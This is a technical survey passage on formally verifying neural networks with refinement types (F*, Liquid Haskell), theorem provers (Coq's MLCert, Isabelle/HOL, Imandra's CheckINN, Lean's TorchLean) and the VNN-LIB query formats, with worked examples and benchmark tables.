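The checker begins with the input types, which give it the assumptions 0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.1 and 0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.1. The output type gives it the goal that `run model [x₁; x₂]` equals [1]. To make the goal usable, the definitions of `run` and `model` have to replace their names. The goal then concerns only numbers:

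S(−0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) = 1

Here S is the threshold function, which returns 1 for sums of at least zero and 0 for negative sums. The solver looks for a counterexample, so the checker negates the goal. Since S can return only 0 or 1, a counterexample must make the sum negative, and the question for Z3 becomes whether any x₁ and x₂ satisfy all of these:

0.9 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1.1, 0.9 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.1, −0.9 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ < 0

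The smallest possible sum is −0.9 + 0.45 + 0.45 = 0, which is not negative, so Z3 can answer "unsat" and the function has its declared type. There is no margin, so if the tolerance were 0.11, Z3 could return the counterexample (0.89, 0.89), where the sum is −0.01.

An assertion that begins "for all m and n" leads to the same kind of question, because its negation is "there exist m and n for which the condition fails". The solver can therefore treat m and n as unknowns and needs no special method for quantifiers.

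Replacing a function's name with its definition is safe only if the function always gives the same result for the same input and has no side effects. Pure functions in F* and Liquid Haskell meet this condition, and Komendantskaya and colleagues explain that the meaning of pure programs can therefore be expressed directly in the solver's logic. A Python object can change while the program runs, so its class definition alone does not determine what it will compute.

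Liquid Haskell turns types into solver formulas in much the same way, as *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) explains.

### What `reflect` does

Liquid Haskell adds refinement types to Haskell through special comments, which the ordinary compiler ignores. *Liquid Haskell* (Vazou, 2016) presents the system as a way to turn Haskell into a theorem prover. By default, the system's logic does not contain the functions that run a neural network, so users need to add them before they can prove anything about the network.

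In Liquid Haskell, the annotation `reflect` copies a function's definition into the logic, which lets refinement types refer to the function. The software consultancy Tweag (2022) shows its use on a small language of expressions with variables. The function `freeVarBound` computes an upper bound on the free variables in an expression, meaning those that no surrounding function introduces. Once `freeVarBound` is reflected, a refinement type can require, for example, that the bound be zero.

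In the Lazuli example, both the layer and the network carry the annotation, which lets Liquid Haskell use the weights in its proofs. If the network were not reflected, its type would still specify two inputs and one output, but not what the network computes.

The `reflect` annotation works only when the function's definition is available. In an example by Tweag (2024), a programmer tries to reflect `lookup`, a standard Haskell function for searching a list of pairs, and gets an error because its definition is in a library module. This restriction affects neural networks because efficient matrix code usually comes from libraries. A verified network needs versions of multiplication and addition that Liquid Haskell can reflect, and these may not be the fastest.

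Lazuli's conditions then use two kinds of refinement. `TRUE` is the type of Boolean values that equal `True`, and `Truthy` is the type of real numbers from 0.9 to 1.1. One of its tests has the type

test5 : Truthy → Truthy → TRUE

The body of `test5` runs the network on the two inputs and compares the result with 1. In ordinary Haskell this comparison could be true or false, but the refined type requires it to always be true, so Liquid Haskell must prove the robustness condition before it accepts the function.

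Liquid Haskell translates Haskell's floating-point type `Double` to exact real numbers in the solver, as *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) explains. A successful check therefore proves a property of the network in exact arithmetic, but the compiled program rounds at every step. The same paper classes Liquid Haskell as an auto-active verifier, which takes code and specification together and runs without interaction until it succeeds or fails. The programmer can add hints and try again, but cannot intervene during the proof search, as one can in Coq.

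### Sigmoid and softmax

Multiplying an unknown input by a fixed weight is linear, and a ReLU or a threshold adds only a choice between linear cases. The sigmoid is harder, because it involves an exponential:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Z3 solves linear problems with a form of the simplex method. For products of unknowns, it uses a slower procedure based on cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which divides space into regions where polynomials keep the same sign. Komendantskaya and colleagues point out that neither method handles exponentials. The only solver they knew of in 2020 that supported such functions directly was MetiTarski, which, according to its documentation, is unlikely to find a proof for problems with more than four or five continuous variables. They therefore suggest replacing the activation function with straight line segments, either during or after training.

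The documentation for both libraries lists sigmoid as a supported activation but does not define it. The example is strong evidence that another function replaces the true sigmoid. StarChild asserts that the network's output at (1, 1) is exactly 1 and that its other outputs are exactly 0. In real arithmetic, a true sigmoid is strictly between 0 and 1, so these assertions would be false for any finite weights.

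The bias even suggests which replacement the library uses. The worst case for a falsy and a truthy input is 0.24 and 1.24, which add up to 1.48. The weighted sum is then

(228,300 × 1.48 − 337,910) / 13 = −26 / 13 = −2

A true sigmoid gives about 0.12 at −2, but StarChild asserts 0. The sigmoid's tangent at z = 0 is ½ + z/4, which reaches 0 at z = −2. The library probably uses this line and cuts it off at 0 and 1. The weights and bias would then place the hardest permitted input at the edge of the flat part.

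This replacement differs from the true sigmoid by at most about 0.12, with the largest difference at −2 and 2. The difference hardly matters for the example network, because a result of 0.12 is still much closer to 0 than to 1. In a network with several sigmoid layers, errors can grow from layer to layer. A proof about the straight-line version then needs a separate bound on the difference before it applies to the trained network.

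Another option is to loosen the specification. *Amethyst*, a later Agda library based on the same principles, requires outputs to be within 0.2 of 0 or 1. Its example network has weights of 50 and a bias of −75, and allows inputs the same tolerance. In the worst cases the weighted sum is −5 or +5, where a true sigmoid gives about 0.007 or 0.993. The condition would therefore hold with either the true sigmoid or its replacement.

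Softmax takes all the scores in a layer and turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

Each softmax output depends on every score and involves exponentials and division, so a fixed linear function of one variable can't replace it. Both libraries list softmax as supported, again without defining it. A checker can leave softmax out for many robustness claims because it never changes the order of the scores. If class 3 has the highest score before softmax, it has the highest probability afterwards. But checking a claim such as "the probability of class 3 is at least 0.9" requires softmax or a proven approximation to it.

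### From Keras to Fashion MNIST

StarChild includes a script, `convert.py`, that translates some models saved by Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, into F* source files. Slides by Komendantskaya and colleagues show the intended workflow. The programmer processes the data and trains the network in Python, exports it with the script, and writes the conditions as types. F* then calls Z3 to check them.

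The exported file is a snapshot, so anyone who retrains the network has to run the script again. F* cannot check whether the script copied the numbers correctly, so the script is part of the trusted base if the Keras model is deployed.

StarChild comes with two models trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. According to its documentation, F* "chokes up when type checking the larger of the models". The documentation gives no error message or running time, and no comparable result for Lazuli.

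The file name of the model used to demonstrate the script indicates a network with 100 inputs, 64 hidden ReLU nodes and 10 softmax outputs. It also contains the letters PCA, for principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, so the 100 inputs are probably summaries of the 784 pixels in an image. A robustness condition on this network would limit changes in the summaries and not in the pixels themselves. The number of constants is

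100 × 64 + 64 + 64 × 10 + 10 = 7,114

The larger of the two models must have at least about this many, but it may still be far smaller than the digit classifier with 101,770 constants.

The size of the data is one likely cause of the failure. An exported F* file contains every weight, in lists whose lengths must match the network's type, and F* has to process them all before it can prove anything about the network's behaviour.

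Any condition on behaviour then adds a much larger formula. Komendantskaya and colleagues estimate in their talk abstract that each input of the digit classifier would occur at least 1,280 times in the solver's query, because each of the 10 outputs uses all 128 hidden nodes and each hidden node uses all the inputs. They expected a query that large to overwhelm any SMT solver. The same count for the Fashion MNIST model gives 640 occurrences of each input, or 64,000 in total. Writing each ReLU as "if z ≥ 0 then z else 0" doubles this, because the expression for z appears in both the condition and the result.

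A translator can avoid much of that repetition by naming each hidden value, defining it once, and using the name in the 10 outputs, which reduces the 64,000 occurrences to 6,400. *Amethyst*'s documentation supports the idea that wordy formulas were a problem for the older libraries. It attributes the "far more concise SMT queries" of the Agda library to a translation that its developers could adapt to networks, whereas StarChild and Lazuli depend on the translations built into F* and Liquid Haskell.

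Shortening the formulas would not remove the ReLUs, and 64 undecided ReLUs produce up to 2⁶⁴ cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) recommends building a solver for the task, such as Reluplex, instead of treating the SMT solver as a black box. This is difficult with a refinement type checker because it sends queries in a general form to a general-purpose solver.

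The documentation does not make clear which obstacle stopped F*. If the model fails to type check even without a robustness condition, the cause is the volume of data. If it fails only when the condition is added, the cause is more likely the size of the formula or the number of cases.

Refinement types can handle large programs when the code is divided into functions that can each have their own type. *From Safety To Termination And Back* (2014) describes using Liquid Haskell on more than 10,000 lines of existing Haskell libraries. With a modest number of hints, the tool proved that functions terminate and checked various safety properties, and it found a subtle bug in how a text library handled Unicode characters. In such code, a checker verifies each function once against its type and uses only that type wherever other code calls the function, so most formulas stay small.

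A trained network has few places where the work can be divided in this way. According to the 2020 slides, only its inputs and outputs have a clear meaning, and even that meaning is somewhat blurred. Nobody can write down in advance what a particular hidden node should compute, so the node has no natural type. A tool could calculate a range for each node and use that as its type, much as network verifiers use bounds, but the documentation for StarChild and Lazuli does not describe this step.

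Development of both libraries has stopped or nearly stopped. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to Lazuli to November 2022 and the last change to StarChild to March 2023. StarChild's owner archived it that September. Amethyst sends its queries from Agda to separately installed solvers, and its documentation lists a connection to the network verifier Marabou as pending.

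## Networks defined inside a theorem prover: Coq, Isabelle/HOL, Imandra and Lean

StarChild and Lazuli give a type checker access to a network's weights but leave the proofs to an SMT solver. A theorem prover can hold the same weights, and its users can also reason about them with induction, probability theory and calculus. They can prove theorems about every network of a certain kind, whereas a solver query concerns one particular network with fixed weights.

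### MLCert: bounding the error rate in Coq

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) prove a claim about average performance instead of robustness. Their Coq library, MLCert, bounds the gap between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data.

Suppose that m labelled examples come independently from an unknown distribution, and that training uses them to choose a network h. The empirical accuracy of h is the share of those examples that it labels correctly. Its expected accuracy is the probability that it labels a new example from the same distribution correctly. The theorem is

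Pr[expected accuracy + ε < empirical accuracy] ≤ |H| · e^(−2ε²m)

Here H is the set of all networks that training could have produced, and |H| is the number of networks in it. The theorem limits the chance that the network's accuracy on the training data exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε.

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the bound e^(−2ε²m) for a single network chosen without looking at the data. A trained network depends on the data, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. Bagnall and Stewart therefore add up the bounds for all the networks in H. The sum bounds the chance that any network in H, including the trained one, has an accuracy on the training data that exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε.

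The sum is useful only if H is finite. MLCert represents weights as bit vectors (fixed-length strings of bits), so b bits can describe at most 2ᵇ networks. With real numbers as weights, H would be infinite. The proof uses only the size of H, so it doesn't have to multiply the weights or reason about rounding.

Bagnall and Stewart tested the bound on handwritten digits from EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, with 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images. Their network has one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs, so it has 784 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 7,940 weights. They trained it once with 16 bits per weight and once with 2.

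| Bits per weight | Bits in total | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Bound from training data | Bound from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,944 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 | 127,104 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The bounds from test data are much tighter because nobody used the test images to choose the network. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies directly, without the factor |H|. With a margin of 0.016 on the test set, the chance that the bound fails is about one in a billion.

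The accuracy bounds computed from training data weaken as H grows. Cutting the weights to 2 bits each lowers accuracy by about three points but raises the guaranteed accuracy from 53% to 77%. Each bit added to the network's total size doubles |H|, and offsetting that at ε = 0.05 takes about 139 more training examples. The digit classifier, with 101,770 constants stored as 32-bit numbers, would need about 450 million examples. Bagnall and Stewart acknowledge that their method is unrealistic for deep networks with many more parameters than training examples.

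One suggested way to get tighter bounds is to use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. It can replace a count of the functions in the class, even when the class is infinite. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) develops this approach in Lean.

The MLCert theorem covers every distribution, training set and training method, so no solver query could express it. Bagnall and Stewart represent training as an unspecified function from data to weights, so the theorem applies to networks trained in TensorFlow without a model of how TensorFlow works.

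The guarantee also does not establish that the network is correct on any particular input. A network with a 94% bound may still be wrong 6% of the time, and an attacker may be able to find those inputs. The bound assumes that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Bagnall and Stewart suggest that such bounds could support a proof that a brake controller stops a car with high probability, but they do not give that proof.

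Some of the work takes place outside Coq's logic. A Python script writes the trained weights into a Coq file. Coq then turns the network into an executable program, and a small unverified program feeds it the images. The accuracy figures are therefore measured, and Coq proves only a bound on how far they can exceed the network's true accuracy. That proof relies on axioms about floating-point numbers and vectors, and on two textbook inequalities that Bagnall and Stewart assume without proof.

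### Importing classifiers into Isabelle/HOL

In *Formalizing Neural Networks*, Brucker and Stell (2026) give certification as a practical reason to define networks in a theorem prover. At their highest levels, the safety standard BS EN 50128 and the security standard Common Criteria require a formal specification of the system. Existing certification tools also depend on human-readable program code, which a trained network lacks. Brucker and Stell first described their Isabelle/HOL library in a 2023 paper, whose main example was a network that classifies digits on a dot-matrix display.

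The library reads networks that TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, saves as a text file describing the layers and a binary file containing the weights. An Isabelle command decodes both files and creates the corresponding definitions in the logic. Users therefore do not need a separate conversion script like the one for StarChild, but the importer is still ordinary program code and part of the trusted base.

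Brucker and Stell define networks both as directed graphs with neurons as nodes, as in textbooks, and as sequences of layers, as in TensorFlow. The layered model has two versions, one using lists and the other using vectors and matrices. The list version runs more efficiently, and they recommend it for checking a particular network, while the matrix version is better for proving general theorems. They proved that the two versions give the same results, so a user can prove a theorem using the matrix version and then apply it to an imported network stored as lists.

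A large part of the library, more than 50 pages in its printed form, concerns Lipschitz continuity. A network f has this property with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

This is a form of global robustness, which Reluplex could prove only for small networks. A general theorem can avoid the search by showing that if each layer has a known Lipschitz constant, the product of these constants is a valid L for the whole network, however many ReLUs it contains.

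The product may be much larger than the network's best constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, for which the best constant is 1. Suppose distance means the largest change in any coordinate. The hidden layer turns x into the pair (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), which changes by no more than x does, so its constant is 1. The output layer adds two numbers, so its constant is 2, and the product is also 2. In a deep network, these overestimates multiply from layer to layer.

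The 2026 version uses a compass and a classifier for lines on a grid as examples. Brucker and Stell describe them as small case studies, and they are better evidence that the definitions work than that the method scales.

Isabelle/HOL can also state theorems that don't mention a trained network. In *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function and Formal Proof of the Universal Approximation Theorem*, Bryant, Woodcock and Foster (2025) proved a classic result about what networks can represent. In its usual form, the theorem is that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any positive tolerance, some network with one hidden layer of sigmoids stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

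A solver cannot express this claim, which ranges over all continuous functions and over networks of every width. The proof also works with the true sigmoid, whose exponential is beyond Z3's usual methods. However, the theorem only establishes that a suitable network exists and does not help determine whether training has found one.

### CheckINN: three ways to store a matrix

Imandra is a theorem prover originally designed for financial infrastructure. Its language is a subset of OCaml, a functional programming language, so every definition can also run as a program. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Passmore and colleagues, 2022) presents a library in which a network is a function composed of layers. The library has fully connected layers, as well as the convolution, pooling and flattening layers that image classifiers use. A Python script converts networks trained in Keras.

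Imandra has neither dependent nor refinement types, so a matrix type cannot include the matrix's size. Desmartin and colleagues tried three matrix encodings and found that the choice affected which proofs succeeded.

The first encoding stores a matrix as a list of rows, each a list of numbers. Lists suit induction because a list is either empty or an element followed by a shorter list. But the prover has to unfold the definition of the list step by step to read an entry far along it. Its functions check dimensions at run time and return an error if the dimensions do not match.

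The second encoding is a function that returns the number of rows, the number of columns or the value at position (i, j), so the prover can look up an entry directly. The function returns 0 for positions outside the stated dimensions. Proofs therefore need no error handling, but layers of the wrong size no longer cause an error.

This version initially worked only with whole numbers. The function has a single return type, so real entries also make the row and column counts real numbers. Imandra accepts a recursive function only after proving that it terminates. Recursion that counts down through real numbers is not guaranteed to terminate, so Desmartin and colleagues had to define a function that rounds down to an integer and prove several lemmas about it.

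The third encoding uses records, so the dimensions can be integers while the entries are real. It seems tidier than the function with real-valued dimensions, but the function clearly performed better on the ACAS Xu networks.

### Theorems about networks of any size

Desmartin and colleagues used the list encoding to prove that, in any fully connected network with only positive weights and biases, increasing some of the inputs never decreases an output, provided the inputs are positive. The theorem holds for any number of layers and nodes.

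The proof is by induction on the layers. Imandra found six possible forms of induction, reduced them to two and chose one, but then needed two lemmas. One lemma states that a layer with positive weights and biases turns positive inputs into positive outputs. The other states that increasing the inputs to such a layer cannot decrease its outputs. Together they extend the argument from one layer to the next, and with them Imandra completed the proof automatically.

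Training rarely produces a network with only positive weights, so the theorem seldom applies as it stands. Desmartin and colleagues tried to find a more useful theorem for convolutional networks. Their example network classifies 9-by-9 drawings of faces, from a set of 144, as happy or sad. A smile produces high values in two corners of the pooling layer, which summarises the image. The final layer combines these values into a score for each class.

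The goal was to prove that "happy" wins if its weights are larger than those of "sad" wherever the pooled values are extreme. Without further conditions this is false. For example, if the pooled values are (1, 0.4, 0.4), only the first is extreme. If "happy" has weights (1, 0, 0) and "sad" has weights (0.9, 1, 1), "happy" scores 1 and "sad" scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.7. The two ordinary values add 0.8 to the score of "sad", which is more than the 0.1 lead that "happy" gets from the extreme value.

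Desmartin and colleagues corrected the claim by adding either of two conditions. The first requires every pooled value to be 0 or 1, so the ordinary values contribute nothing. Imandra proved this case for vectors of any length. The second requires all the weights to be 0 or 1 and enough of the pooled values to be extreme. Imandra could not find an inductive proof of this case and proved it only for vectors of fixed length, up to a length of 8 within 300 seconds.

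An engineer can use these conditions to build a network that is easier to verify, for example by adding a threshold after the pooling layer. The complete theorem, that the network labels every smiling face as happy, is planned but not yet proved. It also needs a precise definition of a smile, which is possible for 9-by-9 drawings but not for photographs.

### Where Imandra slowed down

Desmartin and colleagues also checked the face classifier's robustness with `blast`, a tactic (an automatic proof method) that calls a solver for Boolean formulas. Because `blast` does not support real numbers, they first converted the network's weights to integers. They tried four definitions of robustness on one happy and one sad image, with a distance of 1.

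| What must hold for every nearby image | Happy image | Sad image |
|---|---|---|
| The network gives the correct label | refuted, 96 s | refuted, 89 s |
| The output differs by at most 1 | proved, 107 s | proved, 108 s |
| The output differs by at most twice the input's change | proved, 111 s | proved, 117 s |
| The correct class scores at least a set threshold | refuted, 90 s | proved, 89 s |

The results depend on the definition. Every image near the sad image reaches the threshold score for "sad", but at least one gets the wrong label because it scores even higher for "happy". Imandra returns such a counterexample as a value that the user can pass to the network.

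The times are long for such a small problem. Desmartin and colleagues suggest restricting the pixels to 0 and 1 to make the search manageable. A distance of 1 then allows at most one pixel to change, which leaves 82 images, the original and 81 variants. A program could run the network on each of them. A proof tool is more valuable when there are too many inputs to list.

The ACAS Xu networks are a harder test, and `blast` did not finish on them even with integer weights. The function encoding combined with Imandra's general-purpose automation did better. Desmartin and colleagues gave Imandra two rules, one for each phase of a ReLU, and stopped it from unfolding the definition of ReLU. Imandra then applied a rule only after establishing the sign of the input, instead of splitting the proof at every ReLU.

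They still had to prune the networks to 10% of their original size by removing the weights closest to zero. An ACAS Xu network with six layers of 50 ReLUs has about 13,300 constants, so roughly 1,300 remained. On one pruned network with integer weights, Imandra took just under 90 seconds to prove property 1, which requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed value when the intruder is distant and much slower.

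With real weights, 24 of the 44 runs on property 1 timed out, compared with 2 of 41 on property 3. The paper gives the time limit as five minutes in one place and five hours in another. The 20 runs on property 1 that finished took 11 minutes on average, so the five-hour limit must have applied to at least some of them.

The results table also labels all 39 finished runs on property 3 as "SAT". That would normally mean that Imandra had found counterexamples, and that pruning had broken a property Reluplex proved for the original networks. But Desmartin and colleagues write that they verified the pruned networks, so the labels may be reversed.

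In either case, a proof about a pruned network does not apply to the original. The proof is useful only if the aircraft runs the pruned network, and someone would then have to check that this network still gives good advice. Imandra's times on the pruned networks are much shorter than Marabou's on the full ones, but this is not evidence that Imandra is faster, because the networks differ. Desmartin and colleagues suggest connecting Imandra to Marabou, and later work has used Imandra to check Marabou's proofs.

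### TorchLean: one graph with several meanings

Lean 4 is both a theorem prover and a programming language. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a Lean 4 framework for defining, training, running and verifying networks. The code looks much like PyTorch, but tensor types include the shape, so a network with mismatched layers does not pass the type checker.

TorchLean translates a network into a graph of operators. It can interpret this graph over the real numbers to get a mathematical function for proofs, over 32-bit floating-point numbers to get a program to run, or over intervals to compute a range of possible outputs from a range of inputs. Proofs and programs therefore share one definition, so there is no exported copy to keep in sync.

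George and colleagues proved several general results in Lean. One concerns backpropagation, the algorithm that training uses to work out how each weight affects the error. For a graph G, an input x and a vector s that gives the sensitivity of the error to each output, the theorem is

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

where DG(x) is the matrix of derivatives of G at x. The theorem covers every well-typed graph over the real numbers, provided that each operator in it has a correct derivative rule. The proof combines these rules in the order in which the graph applies the operators. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so graphs with ReLUs need an extra condition.

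A second result is that the interval bounds for the whole graph are correct if every operator's rule gives a range that contains all its possible outputs.

George and colleagues also wrote a bit-by-bit definition of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They proved that each basic operation gives the exact result, rounded, as long as no overflow or invalid value occurs. They needed their own definition because Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. The proofs don't show that a real processor follows the definition.

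Other parts of TorchLean come from outside Lean. For fast training, TorchLean calls GPU code that it does not verify. A Python script converts networks and specifications from ONNX and VNN-LIB. Optimised bounds come from α-CROWN, an external method that replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds and adjusts their slopes. TorchLean recalculates these bounds step by step on its own graph rather than simply accepting them.

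Straight-line bounds are often tighter than intervals because they preserve how values depend on each other. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, intervals put ReLU(x + 1) between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x) between 0 and 1, so ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is only known to be between 0 and 2. Keeping x in the formulas gives (x + 1) − x = 1.

George and colleagues compared the methods on 30 verification problems for digit classifiers.

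| Method | Where it ran | Proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| CROWN with adjusted slopes | Lean | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| α-CROWN | outside, ordinary processor | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| α-CROWN | outside, graphics processor | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

The external tool proved more than twice as many cases in less time. Its 13 results count as TorchLean results only after the Lean checker replays them.

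Even the six results that George and colleagues call verified by Lean are weaker than ordinary Lean theorems, because the calculation used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed. The kernel cannot reason about those numbers, so a user has to trust that the compiled program ran correctly and that rounding did not affect the result.

Another test used a classifier for 8-by-8 digit images. Of 360 test images, it labelled 349 correctly, and the checker certified 318 as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in any input. Each check took about 0.03 milliseconds. However, the classifier is a single linear layer with no ReLUs, so the checker had no cases to split.

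Precise, bit-by-bit arithmetic is slow in Lean. In one experiment, George and colleagues refined a neural controller by searching for inputs where it failed. The search took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long.

Besides TorchLean, George and colleagues mention similar work in Lean, including TensorLib, a verified tensor library still under development, and proofs about Hopfield networks, an older type of network used as a model of memory.

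### Three operators against 3,500

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* argues for keeping networks out of the prover. It notes that the PyTorch format has 3,500 operators and that a trained network may have millions of parameters. It also argues that earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three operators and all ran into problems of scale. Three of its authors, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and Passmore, also worked on CheckINN, so they know these problems first-hand.

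The figure of three is accurate for MLCert, which defines a network with three cases: an input, a ReLU and a weighted sum. It is too low for the other libraries. CheckINN also has convolution, flattening and two kinds of pooling, and the Isabelle importer recognises more than 15 activation functions. These totals are still far below 3,500.

The number of operators a prover supports is a poor measure of what it can handle, since many networks use only a few. The ACAS Xu networks need only multiplication, addition and ReLU. CheckINN supports all three, yet Imandra succeeded only after Desmartin and colleagues had removed 90% of the weights. Supporting more operators would not have helped, because the number of weights and the number of undecided ReLUs are more serious obstacles.

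TorchLean weakens the claim that representing realistic networks is impractical. Its operators include convolution, softmax and attention, the main component of language models, and its examples include a small GPT-style model. It can also train networks and exchange weights with PyTorch, whereas the 2026 paper states that no known theorem prover can work with the main machine-learning libraries. But each new operator requires a definition, a derivative rule, rules for bounds and a model of its rounding, so covering all of PyTorch this way would take enormous effort.

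TorchLean is much weaker evidence against the claim about verification. Its GPT-style example runs, but George and colleagues do not prove that it meets a behavioural specification. Their robustness results are for digit classifiers, and the external tool did better on the harder ones.

The 2026 paper acknowledges that hiding the network prevents any reasoning about its internal structure, but says its authors know of no practical case that needs such reasoning. The theorems on monotonicity and Lipschitz constants do need it, and applying them can take little computation. Once someone has proved the monotonicity theorem, applying it to a network requires only checking that every weight and bias is positive. For the digit classifier, this check takes a single pass through its constants, with no search.

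## CAISAR and VNN-LIB: specifications written for solvers

A network verifier takes a trained network in ONNX format and a query in VNN-LIB format, and returns "sat" or "unsat", without needing a host language. The ONNX file holds the weights and the operator graph. The query contains only conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, so adding hidden layers doesn't make it longer.

### A query and its network

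The first version of VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. In this version, variables whose names begin with X are entries of the input tensor, and those whose names begin with Y are entries of the output tensor, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*.

Take the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes the absolute value of x. Suppose that its output must stay below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. The query is:

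```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 1.5))
```

The first line gives the bounds on the input. The second negates the requirement, because the query describes a counterexample. The output never exceeds 1, so a verifier returns "unsat", which means that the property holds. With 1.0 in place of 1.5, it would return "sat" and an input such as X0 = 1.

The person who writes the query has to negate the property. For a digit classifier that should label an image as 3, the negated property is an "or" of nine comparisons, Y0 ≥ Y3, Y1 ≥ Y3 and so on, one for each wrong digit. If they forgot to negate it, they would be asking whether any nearby image gets the right label. The original image normally does, so the verifier would return "sat", and the user would wrongly conclude that the network is not robust.

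The one-line robustness formula grows to a couple of thousand lines mainly because every input needs a lower and an upper bound. The image network in Cordeiro and colleagues' example has 792 inputs, so the query needs 1,584 bounds for the inputs alone. For VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 150,528 inputs, the same property takes 301,056 bounds.

### What the first version leaves out

Cordeiro and colleagues find four faults in VNN-LIB, including the length of its specifications. The language has no definitions or tensor variables, so an author can't name a condition such as "valid image" and reuse it.

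A query also can't refer to more than one network or to a network's hidden nodes. This rules out comparing a network with its retrained version and checking global robustness, which involves two runs of the same network. The usual workaround is to merge the networks, or the copies of one network, into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one that will be deployed, and that it doesn't mark which parts are copies, so the verifier can't reuse bounds from one copy in the other.

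The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, contain several such workarounds, which their authors explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One benchmark requires the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller to stay close to a linear function of its input, so its authors added a connection that copies the inputs into the output, where the query could refer to them. Another, on electrical power flow, has sines and cosines moved into the network because VNN-LIB does not support them. A third comes from databases, where one network's prediction determines which of several others runs next. Its authors trained a single larger network instead, so a proof about the benchmark does not apply to the original system.

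VNN-LIB also had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning. According to Roy and colleagues, verifiers implemented incompatible variants of the language. Without a defined meaning, nobody can prove that a verifier checks the right property or that a compiler produces the right query.

ONNX has the same problem. Cordeiro and colleagues cite its documentation for convolution, which describes the operator in one sentence, without a formula. For details of other operators, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. Two verifiers could therefore interpret the same file as different functions. A working group formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-related systems, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

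The last fault is that a VNN-LIB query can't refer to a dataset. A network only has to behave well on the inputs it will receive in use. For photographs, nobody can define that set exactly, so people usually approximate it with small regions around known examples. Someone then has to generate the bounds for every example, and training sets range from thousands of examples to hundreds of millions.

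### VNN-LIB 2.0

The second version, released in 2026, requires each query to declare its networks, along with the type and shape of every input and output. The following query, which omits the opening line with the version number, concerns two runs of one network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
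  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query describes a case in which a larger input gives a smaller output, so "unsat" means that the network never decreases. For the absolute-value network the answer is "sat", because the inputs X = −1 and U = 0 give the outputs 1 and 0. The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same file, so the verifier can share bounds between them. A similar declaration, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same layout but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Queries can also refer to hidden nodes and to networks with several inputs or outputs.

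Roy and colleagues give the language a formal grammar, a type system and a mathematical meaning, and have written all three in the theorem prover Agda to check that they are consistent. They define a query as satisfiable if some input tensors make every assertion true, given the functions that the networks compute.

Those functions have to come from ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from a network format, such as its number types and a function for each model, and call the list a network theory. Each ONNX version can then supply its own theory without any change to VNN-LIB. A proof about a VNN-LIB compiler can now treat the network as an unknown function, but a proof about a whole verifier still needs a formal definition of the ONNX operators.

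The type `real` in the example addresses another ambiguity, which is the kind of arithmetic the verifier may assume. Many verifiers treat networks as functions on real numbers, although deployed networks use floating-point numbers. A specification writer who chooses `real` permits this and accepts that rounding could invalidate the result. A type such as `float32` requires the verifier to account for rounding.

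Some of the original complaints still apply to the new grammar. It has no quantifiers, named conditions or links to datasets, and specification writers have to negate the property. It also requires a full index for every tensor entry, as in `X[0,2]`, so a robustness query for an image still needs two bounds per pixel. Roy and colleagues expect higher-level tools to generate such queries.

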